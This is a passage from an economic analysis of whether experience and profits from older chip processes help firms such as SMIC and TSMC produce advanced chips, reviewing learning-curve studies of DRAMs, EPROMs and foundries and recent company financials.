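The jump has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a firm's cumulative output of a new chip grows from 1 million to 16 million while its cost per chip halves. If only new chips count, experience has doubled four times, and the learning rate is 16 percent. If the firm's experience with older chips is worth another 10 million new chips, its total grows from 11 million to 26 million, or about one and a quarter doublings, and the same fall in cost implies a learning rate of 43 percent. A low learning rate with no spillover can therefore fit much the same data as a high learning rate with a large spillover.

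The shape of the cost curve indicates whether experience with older chips carries over to new ones. If it does, cost falls slowly with the first new chips and faster later, because early output adds little to a large existing stock of experience. Anything else that kept prices high early in a generation's life would produce the same pattern and could be mistaken for a spillover.

That may have happened with the 1M chip. Irwin and Klenow's formula assumes that firms have spare capacity. In a shortage, firms can charge more than the formula allows. Irwin and Klenow report that the economist Kenneth Flamm was confident that DRAM makers were short of capacity from mid-1988 to mid-1989, when the 1M chip was still fairly new.

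A separate check also weakens the 1M result. Without experience from the old generation, the model explains 76 percent of the variation in the 1M data. Adding that experience raises this to 87 percent, but adding a steady time trend instead raises it to 92 percent and cuts the 1M learning rate to 1.3 percent. Irwin and Klenow didn't publish a version with both, so their paper doesn't show whether the 0.13 estimate would hold with the trend included. The 16K result looks more reliable, because old-generation experience improves the fit for 16K chips more than the trend does.

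Adding a time trend isn't a reliable correction either. For the 4M chip, it raises the estimated learning rate to 31.5 percent, but it also implies that without learning, costs would have risen by about 17 percent every quarter, which is hard to believe. Within a single generation, output and time move too closely together for the data to separate their effects well.

The estimates of zero are also doubtful. The oddest is for the 5-volt version of the 16K chip, where experience with the standard 16K chip apparently had no value. It's hard to believe that a firm could make millions of one and learn nothing useful about the other. The method may have missed some of the learning that took place, especially since it infers a firm's advantage only from market share.

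The model also includes a constant cost level for each firm, to account for past research and other lasting differences. If years of DRAM production had given a firm better engineers and cleaner factories that made every later chip cheaper by a fixed percentage, the constant would include that benefit and ρ could still be zero. The same is true of the general lessons a latecomer learns from its first well-run factory. Irwin and Klenow tested the narrower question of whether producing more old chips keeps lowering the cost of new ones.

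Irwin and Klenow's study leaves out other experience altogether. They assumed that only the generation immediately before the new one could help, so they didn't test whether 4K experience was useful for 64K chips. Their data exclude companies that made DRAMs only for their own use, such as IBM, whose engineers reported that a yield improvement at one plant quickly reached the others. They also counted only DRAMs, though a newcomer with no DRAM experience might have made other chips for years. The "technology driver" claim that making DRAMs taught firms to make other kinds of chip therefore can't be tested with these data.

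Irwin and Klenow also give no engineering reason why old experience should help at 16K and 1M but not at 256K or 4M. Kim (1998) points out in *Trouble Management in DRAM Fabrication* that they related output to cost without examining the learning itself. How much experience carried over probably depended on which steps and machines each factory kept, which sales data don't record.

### Intel's lead in EPROMs

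Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, came to a different conclusion about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off and that users can erase with ultraviolet light. Gruber called learning between generations "pervasive" and suggested that it could explain how Intel stayed in the lead for generation after generation. As with DRAMs, Gruber found that firms learned mostly from their own output and partly from their rivals', and that it didn't particularly matter whether those rivals were domestic or foreign.

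Experience with older chips also seems to have affected when firms moved to the next generation. Gruber (1995), in *Market Structure, Learning and Product Innovation*, found that the further a firm had gone down the learning curve with an old EPROM, the more likely it was to be early with the next. This conflicts with the Jovanovic and Nyarko model, in which skilled firms keep the technology they know. It is also some of the better evidence that old production brings a new process sooner, as well as making it cheaper.

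A well-run firm would probably sell a lot of the old chip and also be early with the new one, whether or not experience with the old chip helped. Long leads therefore don't show whether experience carries over. Gruber's *Product Innovation and Persistence of Leadership* (1990) noted a striking regularity in chipmakers' market shares from one generation to the next, and modelled it as the result of three different strategies for when to enter a new generation.

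Siebert and Zulehner (2008), in *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure*, used quarterly data on 14 DRAM generations from 1974 to 2004 and found that the ranking of the top sellers was also fairly stable across generations. They thought this might reflect managerial talent or how firms were organised. Their model starts every firm with zero experience in each new generation, so the stability that Gruber attributed to cross-generation learning appears here in a model without such learning.

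Their starting point is an assumption that they support partly by citing Irwin and Klenow, so it isn't independent evidence that the spillover is small. They also report that a DRAM maker that left the market didn't come back in a later generation. This fits Gruber's account better, since one would expect it if continuous production preserved useful knowledge. But a returning firm would also have had to pay for a new factory, whose price rose from about $0.5 billion in 1985 to $5 billion in 2007.

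The two kinds of memory may really have differed. Shin describes how DRAM leadership passed from American to Japanese firms around 1980 and then to Korea. Intel, meanwhile, kept its lead in EPROMs. Intel also made DRAMs, but it does not appear in Siebert's list of DRAM producers after the 1M generation. If Intel's success in EPROMs had come only from general skill at making chips, it should have done better in DRAMs.

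### Another look at 64K to 256K

Siebert's 2010 study re-examined the step from 64K to 256K, one of the steps where Irwin and Klenow had found no carryover of learning. It takes into account that a firm selling both chips competes with itself. Each extra 256K chip lowers the price of the firm's 64K chips, because some buyers can use either. The firm therefore makes fewer 256K chips than it would if it only wanted to gain experience. An economist who overlooks this will think that the firm had little to learn.

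Siebert first estimated how the price of each generation of chips responded to sales of neighbouring generations, then used those estimates in an equation for the price of 256K chips, fitted to 611 observations. The equation has separate terms for a firm's experience with 64K chips and with 256K chips, and for its rivals' experience with each.

Each doubling of a firm's own 256K output cut the cost of those chips by 20.9 percent, and each doubling of its own 64K output cut it by 12.7 percent. Rivals' 64K output had a similar effect, at 12.2 percent. When Siebert left out the competition between generations, the effect of a firm's own 256K output fell to 11.7 percent, but the effect of its own 64K output barely changed.

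Siebert describes this as support for Irwin and Klenow, but it is closer to contradicting them on the step from 64K to 256K, where their estimate is zero to three decimal places.

Siebert's result is uncertain. The exponent for old experience is 0.196 with a standard error of 0.116, so the true value could be zero. Some of the other estimates make little sense, such as those implying that a firm's cost rises slightly when rivals produce more 256K chips or when energy prices fall. Like Irwin and Klenow, Siebert used a single market price and had no cost data for individual firms.

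One of Siebert's checks filled a gap in the earlier study. Experience from two generations back had no significant effect.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the equations. Irwin and Klenow add old chips to new ones in a single stock of experience, so a fixed number of old chips matters less and less as new output grows. Siebert gives old experience a learning curve of its own:

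cost = a × E_new^(−0.341) × E_old^(−0.196)

Here the benefit of old experience never fades. A firm with twice as much of it has costs 12.7 percent lower on its first new chip and on its hundred-millionth. (Strictly, the exponents apply near the average of Siebert's data.)

The two equations also differ on how much making one more old chip is worth. In Irwin and Klenow's, it is always worth ρ new chips. In Siebert's, it is worth 0.57 × E_new / E_old, which is about 0.006 of a new chip when the firm has made a hundred times as many old chips as new ones, and 0.57 when it has made equal numbers of both. Old production would therefore help least when the firm is just starting the new process and most once it has mastered it, which is the opposite of a head start. That is a strange way for learning to work, and a reason to be careful about extending Siebert's 12.7 percent beyond the data behind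 it.

But even if the 12.7 percent figure is accurate, it is the gain from each doubling of cumulative output, and a chipmaker that has already produced older chips for decades takes a long time to double its total.

The studies also differ in how much they take buyers to respond to price. Irwin and Klenow assumed that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1.8 percent, while Siebert's estimates imply about 1 percent. This affects how much of a fall in price is attributed to a fall in cost. Data on yields would remove the need for such assumptions. Chung (2001), in *The learning curve and the yield factor*, followed the yields of individual Korean firms through successive generations of memory chips. With enough such data, researchers could test whether firms that had made more of the old chip started the new one with higher yields.

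The studies agree that a firm learns more about a chip from making that chip than from making its predecessor. They also agree that where old experience does help, much of the benefit seems to reach rivals as well. None of their results supports a spillover from more than one generation back.

The memory firms in these studies were mostly in a better position than a maker of mature chips is today, because they were moving from one recent generation to the next, often while still making both. The move from 28nm to 7nm is four steps, so additional 28nm output probably does no more for a 7nm process than 64K output did for the 256K chip. Foundries might differ from memory makers, since they run many designs on one process, and *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) looks for learning among them. But the memory studies give little reason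 to count each of a country's mature wafers as even a tenth of an advanced wafer.

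## What do studies of contract chipmakers find about learning across processes?

Goldberg and colleagues estimate, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, that a foundry learns 0.18 times as much about a process from making a wafer on a different process as from making one on the process itself. This is the best available estimate for foundries, and several of the memory-chip estimates were close to zero. The 0.18 figure is an average over all pairs of processes, near and far, and the studies that look at distance find a benefit only from the process immediately before. If the figure did hold between 28nm and 7nm, China's older factories would help quite a lot with AI chips.

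### From wafer prices to a learning rate

The Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry association, asks chip designers every quarter what they paid for wafers, how many they bought, and in which country the foundry made them. Goldberg and colleagues used 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019, covering about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for chip designers worldwide. Taiwan supplied 56 percent of the wafers, China 10 percent, Singapore 8 percent and the United States 7 percent. The study leaves out memory chips.

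The responses don't identify the foundry, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single supplier, in effect TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for China.

As with DRAMs, Goldberg and colleagues have to work out costs from prices. Buyers in the data switch readily between foundries, and a supplier that raises its price for a process by 1 percent loses about 16 percent of its orders. A supplier therefore can't charge much more than cost, and the estimates imply a markup of 6 to 17 percent, depending on its market share. Goldberg and colleagues also allow for foundries that set low prices at first to gain experience. To do this, they work backwards from the end of the data, where they assume that little remains to be learned. They then relate cost to experience, allowing for wages, wafer complexity, and fixed differences between countries, processes and quarters.

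Their measure of experience, H, is

H = 1 + own output + 0.18 × own output on other processes + 0.14 × other suppliers' output on the same process

where "own output" means wafers that the supplier has already made on the process in question. Cost is proportional to H^(−0.36). The weights imply that a foundry learns as much from one of its own wafers as from five or six on its other processes, or from about seven that foreign suppliers make on the same process.

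They estimated the equation three times, widening the definition of experience each time.

| What counts as experience | Learning exponent | Cost cut per doubling of experience | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output on the same process | 0.07 | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| The same, plus the supplier's other processes | 0.19 | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| The same, plus other suppliers on the same process | 0.36 | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

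The prices of 90nm wafers show why the rate climbs. Suppliers in Taiwan and Japan started making them early, at high prices that fell fast. Suppliers in China started later, at a much lower price that fell slowly. If we assume that suppliers learn only from their own wafers, those in China seem to have learned almost nothing, and the estimated average learning rate is low. But if China's suppliers started with some of what those in Taiwan and Japan had already learned, an experience curve predicts a low opening price and a slow decline. Other latecomers followed the same pattern on processes between 50nm and 89nm.

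The three rates aren't directly comparable, though, because each describes a doubling of a different total. As with DRAMs, a higher learning rate with a larger stock of experience can fit much the same fall in cost as a lower rate with a smaller one.

### What doubling older output would do

Suppose a foundry has made 100 units on a new process and 10,000 on older ones, and foreign suppliers have made 20,000 on the new process. Then

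H = 1 + 100 + (0.18 × 10,000) + (0.14 × 20,000) = 4,701

The foundry's own work on the new process makes up only 2 percent of this total. Older processes contribute 38 percent and foreign suppliers 60 percent. If the foundry doubles its output on the new process from 100 units to 200, its cost falls by less than 1 percent, because H barely changes. The version of the equation that counts only the foundry's own output would give a 4.5 percent fall.

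If the foundry instead doubles its output on older processes to 20,000 units, H rises to 6,501 and cost falls by about 11 percent. The 0.18 estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the true fall could easily be anywhere from 5 to 14 percent even if everything else in the equation is right.

If export controls cut the foundry off from everything that foreign suppliers have learned, H drops to 1,901 and cost rises 39 percent. Doubling output at its older factories then cuts cost by about 21 percent, because the foundry has so little else to draw on. Its cost is still 9 percent higher than that of a foundry that kept its access and never expanded its older factories.

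The benefit of experience with older processes shrinks as production on the new process grows. Once the isolated foundry has made 5,000 units on the new process, doubling its output on older ones cuts cost by only about 8 percent.

At a weight of 0.18, making another 10,000 units on the older process helps the foundry as much as making 1,800 more on the new one. At a weight of zero, which is roughly what Irwin and Klenow found for several memory chips, doubling the older output would bring no gain in any of these cases.

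The 8 percent case is probably closer to China's position than the 21 percent case. China's cumulative mature output would take about six years to double at its 2023 growth rate, and by then a foundry seriously pursuing a new process will be past its first 100 units. Spread over those six years, an 8 percent saving is a little over 1 percent a year.

The isolated cases also go beyond the evidence. Between 2004 and 2019, foundries in most countries dealt fairly freely with foreign toolmakers and chip designers, so the data contain no long record of a foundry operating without them. An isolated foundry might learn more from its older lines than the equation predicts because it has to, or less because its engineers no longer see how others solved the same problems.

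### How firm is the 0.18?

The estimates have changed a lot between versions of the paper. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), which summarizes the first version, gives a learning rate of 3.4 percent within a process and 4.7 percent when a supplier's processes share experience, based on data ending in 2015. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a set of slides by Goldberg (2025), gives corresponding rates of 10 and 12 percent, and 44 percent after allowing for foreign suppliers. The February 2026 revision of the paper halves the 44 percent figure.

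The weight on other processes has changed too. In the 2025 slides, it was 0.23 when Goldberg included foreign suppliers in the equation and 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, when he left them out. In the 2026 revision, it is about 0.17 or 0.18 either way, and it stays between 0.18 and 0.21 under other assumptions about how foundries compete. Both results are reassuring, but a few months earlier, whether older output mattered at all depended on whether the equation included foreign suppliers.

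The interpretation has changed along with the estimates. Goldberg (2024), in *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, wrote that learning was more specific to the firm than to the process, and that TSMC's real advantage was carrying its expertise from one process to another. In the 2026 revision, however, output on the same process is the strongest source of learning per wafer.

#### Countries in place of firms

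Treating Taiwan as one supplier combines TSMC with UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, even though the two firms differ. Zhuo and Tiew used foundry orders from 2004 to 2015 to estimate that TSMC's cost of making one more wafer was about 14 percent below that of the average manufacturer in Taiwan (*Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*).

The problem is worse for China, because the question there is partly whether SMIC learns from the country's other chipmakers. If Hua Hong makes 90nm wafers and SMIC gets better at 65nm, the equation would show this as one supplier learning across its own processes. Some of the 0.18 may therefore come from learning between firms in the same country, or from two firms happening to improve at once, and the equation can't separate these possibilities.

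#### Older, newer, or just later

The 0.18 estimate applies to all of a supplier's other processes, including newer ones. The equation assumes that a wafer made at 7nm helps production at 28nm as much as a 28nm wafer helps production at 7nm. Foundries do carry methods from their newest lines back to older ones. If TSMC's older processes became cheaper because of what its engineers learned at the frontier, that would raise the estimate just as much as learning carried from older processes to newer ones, which is the direction that matters for China.

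Cumulative output also never falls, so for a supplier that keeps growing, past output on other processes looks much like a steady upward trend. Goldberg and colleagues allow for trends common to all suppliers and for lasting differences between countries, but not for one supplier pulling steadily ahead. TSMC did pull ahead in these years, for many reasons besides its older wafers, including its research budget.

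#### Prices in place of costs

A latecomer's low opening price might not mean that its costs are low. It may need to offer a discount to win customers from a foundry they already know. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017) study how to measure prices when new and established suppliers may charge different amounts for goods of identical quality. A government might also subsidise a foundry's first years on a process. Goldberg and colleagues remove the effect of constant subsidies but say they can't rule out temporary ones. They think temporary subsidies are unlikely to fully explain low opening prices, since latecomers outside China also charged little when they entered.

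Prices can even follow an experience curve because managers set them that way. In an interview that Goldberg quotes, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, says that an integrated-circuit business he ran earlier worked with the Boston Consulting Group and cut its prices automatically every quarter. It did this whether or not the market demanded it, because it expected its costs to follow. An economist who measured learning from those prices alone would find it very regular, even if costs had fallen unevenly.

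Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, gives another reason for caution. Foundry prices drop quickly after a process is launched and then level off, but the cost of building capacity for a given process shows no clear trend over time. Equipment makes up on average 84 percent of the lifetime operating cost of a TSMC wafer, and learning can get more wafers out of the same machines but doesn't make them cheaper. Miao attributes the early fall in prices partly to new competitors and added capacity, and partly to better yields. Goldberg and colleagues also allow for competition, but their result depends on their model of competition being about right.

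#### Wafers in place of working chips

The survey records wafer prices, but chipmakers mainly learn to get more working dies from each wafer. A rise in yield from 70 to 90 percent needn't change the price of a wafer, so a buyer who pays by the wafer can get more working chips for the same money.

Foundries bear part of the risk of poor yield. Goldberg and colleagues cite a TSMC contract, described by Byrne and colleagues, that guaranteed a yield of at least 65 percent on the first 300 wafers. Under such contracts, the foundry replaces wafers that fall below the minimum, so it saves money by fixing a very poor yield but may gain much less from improving one that already meets the minimum. The equation could therefore understate how much experience lowers the cost of a working chip, particularly for large AI dies.

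For a few years the survey asked about yield directly. From 2005 to 2008, yields on all Chinese orders fell in the top bracket, 76 to 100 percent, compared with 89 percent of Taiwanese orders. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that China did better because it mostly made older chips. In 2011 and 2012 the survey asked for exact yields. After adjusting for wafer complexity, Goldberg puts China's yields about one percentage point above Taiwan's, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither comparison tests whether a foundry that has made more chips on older processes gets a better start on a new one.

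The data also stop in 2019, before TSMC began selling 5nm wafers and before the rush for AI chips. They cover the move from flat transistors to fins, but only the very beginning of EUV.

### Near and distant generations

The equation's most damaging limitation is that it gives the same weight to the process just before a new one as to a process from twenty years earlier. The statistical method uses the distance between processes, among other information, to estimate that weight, but the weight doesn't vary with distance. Because it is an average across near and distant processes, it could be badly wrong for China's mature factories, which are several generations behind any AI chip.

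Cabral and Leiblein did separate recent from older experience in their 2001 study of which chipmakers around the world adopted a new manufacturing process. Experience with the immediately preceding process generation made adoption more likely, but they found no evidence that older experience did. In *Monopoly Behavior with Learning Effects and Capacity Constraints*, Cabral (2008) took this to mean that what firms learn soon becomes obsolete.

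They also found no evidence that firms were more likely to adopt the process because other firms in their region had relevant knowledge. This counts against the idea that China's total mature capacity matters, and not just SMIC's own experience. Large firms and memory makers were more likely to adopt than small firms and makers of other chips. Large firms might have had more money, or more engineers to spare.

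The study found no evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule one out. Most firms that run one generation also ran the one before, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two kinds of experience. The study is also about 25 years old, though the technical changes since then, such as fins and multiple patterning, give little reason to think that distant experience has become more useful. Siebert's DRAM study likewise found no significant effect from experience two generations back.

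TSMC executives describe the same kind of short-range learning. In remarks to investors that Goldberg quotes, TSMC expected its 7nm process to "benefit greatly" from its 10nm one, and an improved version of 7nm to "ride on N7 learning". Companies have an interest in telling investors that a new process will go well, but in both cases the benefit TSMC chose to mention came from the immediately preceding process.

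To see how much distance could matter, suppose that the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each step back, and that a supplier's other output is spread evenly over the four preceding processes. If the weights are 0.43, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03, their average is 0.18. A study that estimated a single weight might report that average, but the correct weight for 28nm experience applied to 7nm, four steps later, would be 0.03. The table repeats the earlier illustration with a weight of 0.03, assuming that all 10,000 older units are 28nm.

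| Position of the foundry | Saving from doubling older output, weight 0.18 | Saving, weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new units made, can learn from foreign suppliers | 11% | 3% |
| 100 new units made, cut off | 21% | 18% |
| 5,000 new units made, cut off | 8% | 2% |

The 18 percent figure is high because an isolated beginner has almost no relevant experience, so even a little more makes a large proportional difference. But at a weight of 0.03, making another 10,000 older units adds only as much experience as making 300 new ones. A foundry that can run the new process will soon make those 300 units, and the older output hardly matters after that.

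The rate at which the weight shrinks is invented, and nobody has estimated it for foundries. Goldberg and colleagues' data might make an estimate possible. The data include the process for each order, so an economist could give neighbouring processes one weight and distant ones another, and separate older processes from newer ones. With only seven suppliers, each representing a country or region, the estimate might be too imprecise to be very useful, but even a rough one would be more informative about China than the present average.

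### Lower cost on a process the firm can already run

Goldberg and colleagues estimate their equation from wafers that foundries sold, so firms that tried to develop a process and failed do not appear in the data. They also do not model the decision to start a new process, though they estimate the spillovers partly from the order in which suppliers started.

The equation will therefore give a cost for chips that a foundry can't make. Suppose a foundry has made 10,000 units at 28nm and nothing smaller. With the average weight, that experience is equivalent to about 1,800 units of 3nm production, which implies a reasonable cost at 3nm. But the foundry may have no lithography machines that can print the pattern and no working recipe for the transistor, and making more 28nm wafers wouldn't provide either.

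The adoption study comes closer to addressing this problem because it measures whether a firm took up the new process, but adoption is an imperfect measure of whether the firm could master it. A firm may decline a process it could have mastered if its customers don't need it, and another may adopt one and then struggle with yields for years.

In Miao's data on foundries since 2003, more than 90 percent of upgrades took a foundry forward by a single process. Most of the larger jumps were between mature processes. UMC went straight from 28nm to 14nm, and SMIC went from 28nm to 14nm and then to 7nm, skipping 20nm and 10nm. Neither firm had more than about 5 percent of the total capacity for any process it jumped to. UMC later closed its 14nm production and moved to 22nm.

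People in the industry told Miao that upgrading needs better equipment and ever more precise control of the process, which comes partly from accumulated experience. This supports a role for experience, but mainly recent experience. Foundries might also tend to move up one process at a time because toolmakers and customers plan for the next process and may not be ready if a foundry skips it.

Miao also estimates what it costs to develop the next process, using the upgrade histories of TSMC, Samsung's foundry business, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. A follower pays only 22 percent of the leader's research cost for a comparable step. In the model, this discount comes from the leader having gone first. The model leaves out how many older wafers the follower has made, so it can't rule out that this experience also helps, but it offers a different explanation for how a firm with years of older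 production catches up.

Distant experience could still be essential indirectly. If a firm needs experience at 28nm to reach 14nm, and at 14nm to reach 7nm, then it couldn't have made 7nm chips without 28nm. A study like Cabral and Leiblein's would attribute each advance entirely to experience with the process just before it. This indirect dependence is probably the best defense of the "base" argument against their result, and it may well describe how SMIC got started.

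But while it suggests that having learned to run 28nm well helps, it gives no reason to expect much from running more 28nm now. SMIC has already progressed through 14nm to 7nm, so whatever its engineers learned from 28nm should already show in their 7nm yields. The wafers most likely to help with their next process are the 7nm ones.

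## Do profits from older processes pay for advanced ones?

SMIC's engineers may learn little about 7nm from making more 28nm wafers, but the money from those wafers can still pay for 7nm machines. Mature chips could cover perhaps a third of TSMC's capital spending, and the company would manage without them. SMIC's mature and advanced chips together earned much less cash in 2025 than the company spent on factories, so it needed outside money to cover the rest.

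### How an old factory earns cash

A chip factory costs billions of dollars before it sells anything. Accountants spread that cost over several years as depreciation, a yearly charge against profit for money already spent. When the charge ends, the factory's reported profit rises sharply.

Suppose a mature factory costs $5 billion, sells $2 billion of wafers a year, and spends $1 billion a year on wages, materials and power. If its owner spreads the cost over five years, depreciation is also $1 billion a year and profit is zero. In year six, depreciation has ended, and the same sales bring a profit of $1 billion.

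The factory brought in $1 billion of cash a year throughout, so the owner needs five years to get its money back. Until then, the factory competes with the advanced programme for funds. This matters for China because so many of its mature factories are new. On these invented figures, one that opened in 2024 would have no cash to spare before 2029. Lower wafer prices would lengthen the payback period sharply, to more than eight years if prices were 20 percent lower and to 25 years if they were 40 percent lower.

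### TSMC could do without the money

TSMC reports its wafer revenue by process. The 2025 figures are from its *Operating Results Review*, and the third-quarter 2026 figures are from 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

| Process | Share of wafer revenue, 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nm | – | 8% |
| 3nm | 24% | 33% |
| 5nm | 36% | 28% |
| 7nm | 14% | 10% |
| 16/20nm and larger | 26% | 21% |

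Processes of 28nm and larger made up about 19 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, down from 23 percent the year before. The company's total revenue was $122.4 billion, so those older processes brought in at most about $23 billion. Its capital spending, the money that goes into factories and machines, was $40.9 billion.

TSMC doesn't publish margins by process, so estimating what mature wafers contribute requires an assumption. Across the whole company, cash from operations was about 60% of revenue. If the same was true of mature wafers, they produced about $14 billion in cash, equal to a third of capital spending. Some of this goes back into mature chips. In LSEG's transcript *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says that TSMC is adding mature capacity in Japan and Germany.

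TSMC had about $32 billion left in 2025 after its capital spending. Without the $14 billion, it would still have had $18 billion, more than the $15 billion it paid in dividends. Mature chips matter even less to its budget now. In the third quarter of 2026, processes older than 7nm brought in less than $10 billion of revenue, while capital spending was $13.8 billion. The full-year capital budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes.

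At TSMC, older processes do subsidize the newest one, but they are only slightly older. In July 2026 the company expected the launch of 2nm to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. On third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, that is $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. Gross profit was still about $31 billion, and 3nm and 5nm chips supplied 61 percent of wafer revenue. TSMC is also converting 5nm machines to make 3nm chips, and it shifts capacity between 7nm, 5nm and 3nm as orders change, but not 28nm capacity.

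TSMC has also made money from mature chips as an investor. In the second quarter of 2026, it booked a gain of about $2 billion on its shares in Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry that makes mature chips, though part of that gain was a rise in the value of shares it still held.

### SMIC spends more than it earns

SMIC has much less money to draw on than TSMC. It earned about $1,000 for each 8-inch-equivalent wafer it sold in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC averaged roughly $3,600 in 2025, adjusted for wafer area.

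SMIC's capital spending was $5.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Dolphin Research, and management expected revenue of just over $9 billion for the full year. At that pace, SMIC was spending more than 80 percent of its revenue on factories and machines, while TSMC spent 33 percent. Quartr's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International (981) Q3 2025 earnings summary* gives third-quarter capital spending of $2.39 billion and cash from operations of $0.94 billion, so cash from the whole business, mature and advanced processes together, covered 39 percent of capital spending that quarter.

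Research costs far less than building factories. SMIC spent $203 million on research that quarter, out of a gross profit of $523 million. Its existing business could therefore pay to develop a new process, but not to build the capacity to manufacture with it.

SMIC's results improved a lot in 2026. The table uses figures from *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), and *SMIC profit more than triples on AI-driven chip demand* (2026), by Pan and Baptista.

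| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.38bn | $3.01bn | $3.19bn |
| Gross margin | 22.0% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Operating profit | $351m | $534m | $710m |
| Profit for SMIC's shareholders | $192m | $479m | $428m |

Profit for SMIC's shareholders fell between the second and third quarters of 2026 even though its chip business did better. Second-quarter profit included $194 million from companies in which SMIC owns a stake, including investment funds whose holdings had risen in value. In the third quarter, those stakes produced a loss of $23 million. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) gives profit under Chinese accounting rules with and without one-off items. One-off items made up 43 percent of shareholders' profit in the second quarter and 7 percent in the third. Operating profit is therefore the better measure of what SMIC earns from making chips.

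Depreciation uses no cash, so it should be added back to operating profit. SMIC's production costs for the third quarter of 2026 included $946 million of depreciation, and adding this back gives about $1.66 billion before interest and tax. SMIC's capital spending averaged $1.9 billion a quarter in 2025. If it kept to that rate, the third quarter, its best so far, would nearly have covered its investment.

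That is probably too favourable. SMIC's cash from operations halved from the previous quarter, and its net debt rose. Outside investors in its partly owned subsidiaries were also entitled to 34 percent of the quarter's profit. Depreciation was 30 percent of revenue, against 18 percent at TSMC in 2025. Most of SMIC's factories are evidently still far from earning easy money.

### What SMIC doesn't disclose

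SMIC reports revenue by region, wafer size and application, but not by process, and it does not report profit or capital spending separately for its advanced lines. Its 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *壹评级：中芯国际三季度业绩超预期，接近满产验证盈利弹性* (2026), but SMIC uses them for many mature chips as well as for 7nm. None of its five application categories, which range from smartphones to industrial and automotive chips, is AI.

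Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell which part of the business is paying for the other. SMIC reported an overall gross margin of 29.9 percent for the third quarter of 2026, which could have come from very different mixes. Suppose advanced chips made up 20 percent of revenue, or $638 million. If low yields gave them a gross margin of minus 20 percent, the mature lines must have had a margin of 42 percent and covered the losses. If Chinese buyers with no alternative paid enough to give advanced chips a margin of 50 percent, the mature lines had a margin of only 25 percent, and the advanced chips were helping to pay for mature factories.

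Capital spending has the same problem. A good part of the $5.7 billion presumably went to new production lines for mature processes. To that extent, profits from mature processes were paying for more mature capacity.

### Price wars

Chinese chipmakers have often competed by cutting prices until little profit remains. The Jamestown Foundation reports that they price power management chips, microcontrollers and display drivers 20 to 40 percent below Western rivals. Hua Hong, which makes mature chips, gained production experience in the first quarter of 2025 but earned little profit. Its revenue rose by over 18 percent, to 3.9 billion yuan ($540 million), while its net profit fell by nearly 90 percent.

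The Jamestown Foundation also says that SMIC has sold 28nm products at 60 percent of the market price. This figure may be unreliable. It comes from a single Chinese outlet, and the same passage claims that SMIC's prices forced Micron to cut production, although Micron makes memory chips and isn't a foundry.

Mature chips have been an unreliable source of funds for SMIC. Its gross margin fell from 38.9 percent in the third quarter of 2022 (TechInsights, *SMIC Reports 2022 Third Quarter Results*) to 13.9 percent in the second quarter of 2024 (Nomad76, *SMIC Reports 2024 Third Quarter Results*). Lower prices contributed to the fall, as did weak demand for phones and other consumer goods and depreciation on new factories.

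SMIC's investment does not seem to depend much on what it earns in a given year. In 2022, it had a gross margin of about 38 percent on revenue of $7.3 billion and planned to invest $6.6 billion. In 2025, its margin was only a little over 20 percent, but it spent $5.7 billion in nine months. Gross profit had fallen from roughly $2.8 billion a year to about $2 billion, while investment had, if anything, risen. If mature profits had been holding SMIC back, we would expect it to have invested less after margins fell. SMIC may have used savings or loans for part of its investment, and the split between mature and advanced spending is unknown.

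### State money

A large share of the outside money comes from the Chinese state, best known for its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys stakes in companies such as SMIC and Hua Hong. Goldberg and colleagues put the fund's first round, in 2014, at $47 billion. Provincial and city governments also provide a lot, but no one has a reliable yearly breakdown of their spending. Governments can also provide cheap loans and loan guarantees, which are even harder to count.

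Some estimates cited by the Jamestown Foundation put total state support for Chinese chips at more than $150 billion since 2014, or around $15 billion a year. At the rate of its best quarter in the table, the third quarter of 2026, SMIC would make an operating profit of $2.8 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the state money also went to chip designers, toolmakers and many other firms. But it suggests that the state could replace all of SMIC's profits from older processes if it chose to.

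Equity is particularly useful for funding a new process because a company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares, whereas it must repay a bank loan with interest even if the process fails. The OECD found that Chinese chip firms received much of their support as "below-market equity", meaning that the state accepted a lower return than a private investor would have. Estimates of the size of that support depend on a guess about what return a private investor would have demanded.

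#### How large are the production subsidies?

Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure production subsidies without relying on government records. The cost equation they used to estimate learning doesn't fully explain why each country's production costs differ from Taiwan's, and they treat the unexplained gap as a subsidy.

| Country or region | Unexplained cost gap, relative to Taiwan |
|---|---|
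| Japan | −6.8% |
| South Korea | −6.6% |
| China | −6.3% |
| Singapore | −6.2% |
| Europe | −4.9% |
| United States | −4.3% |

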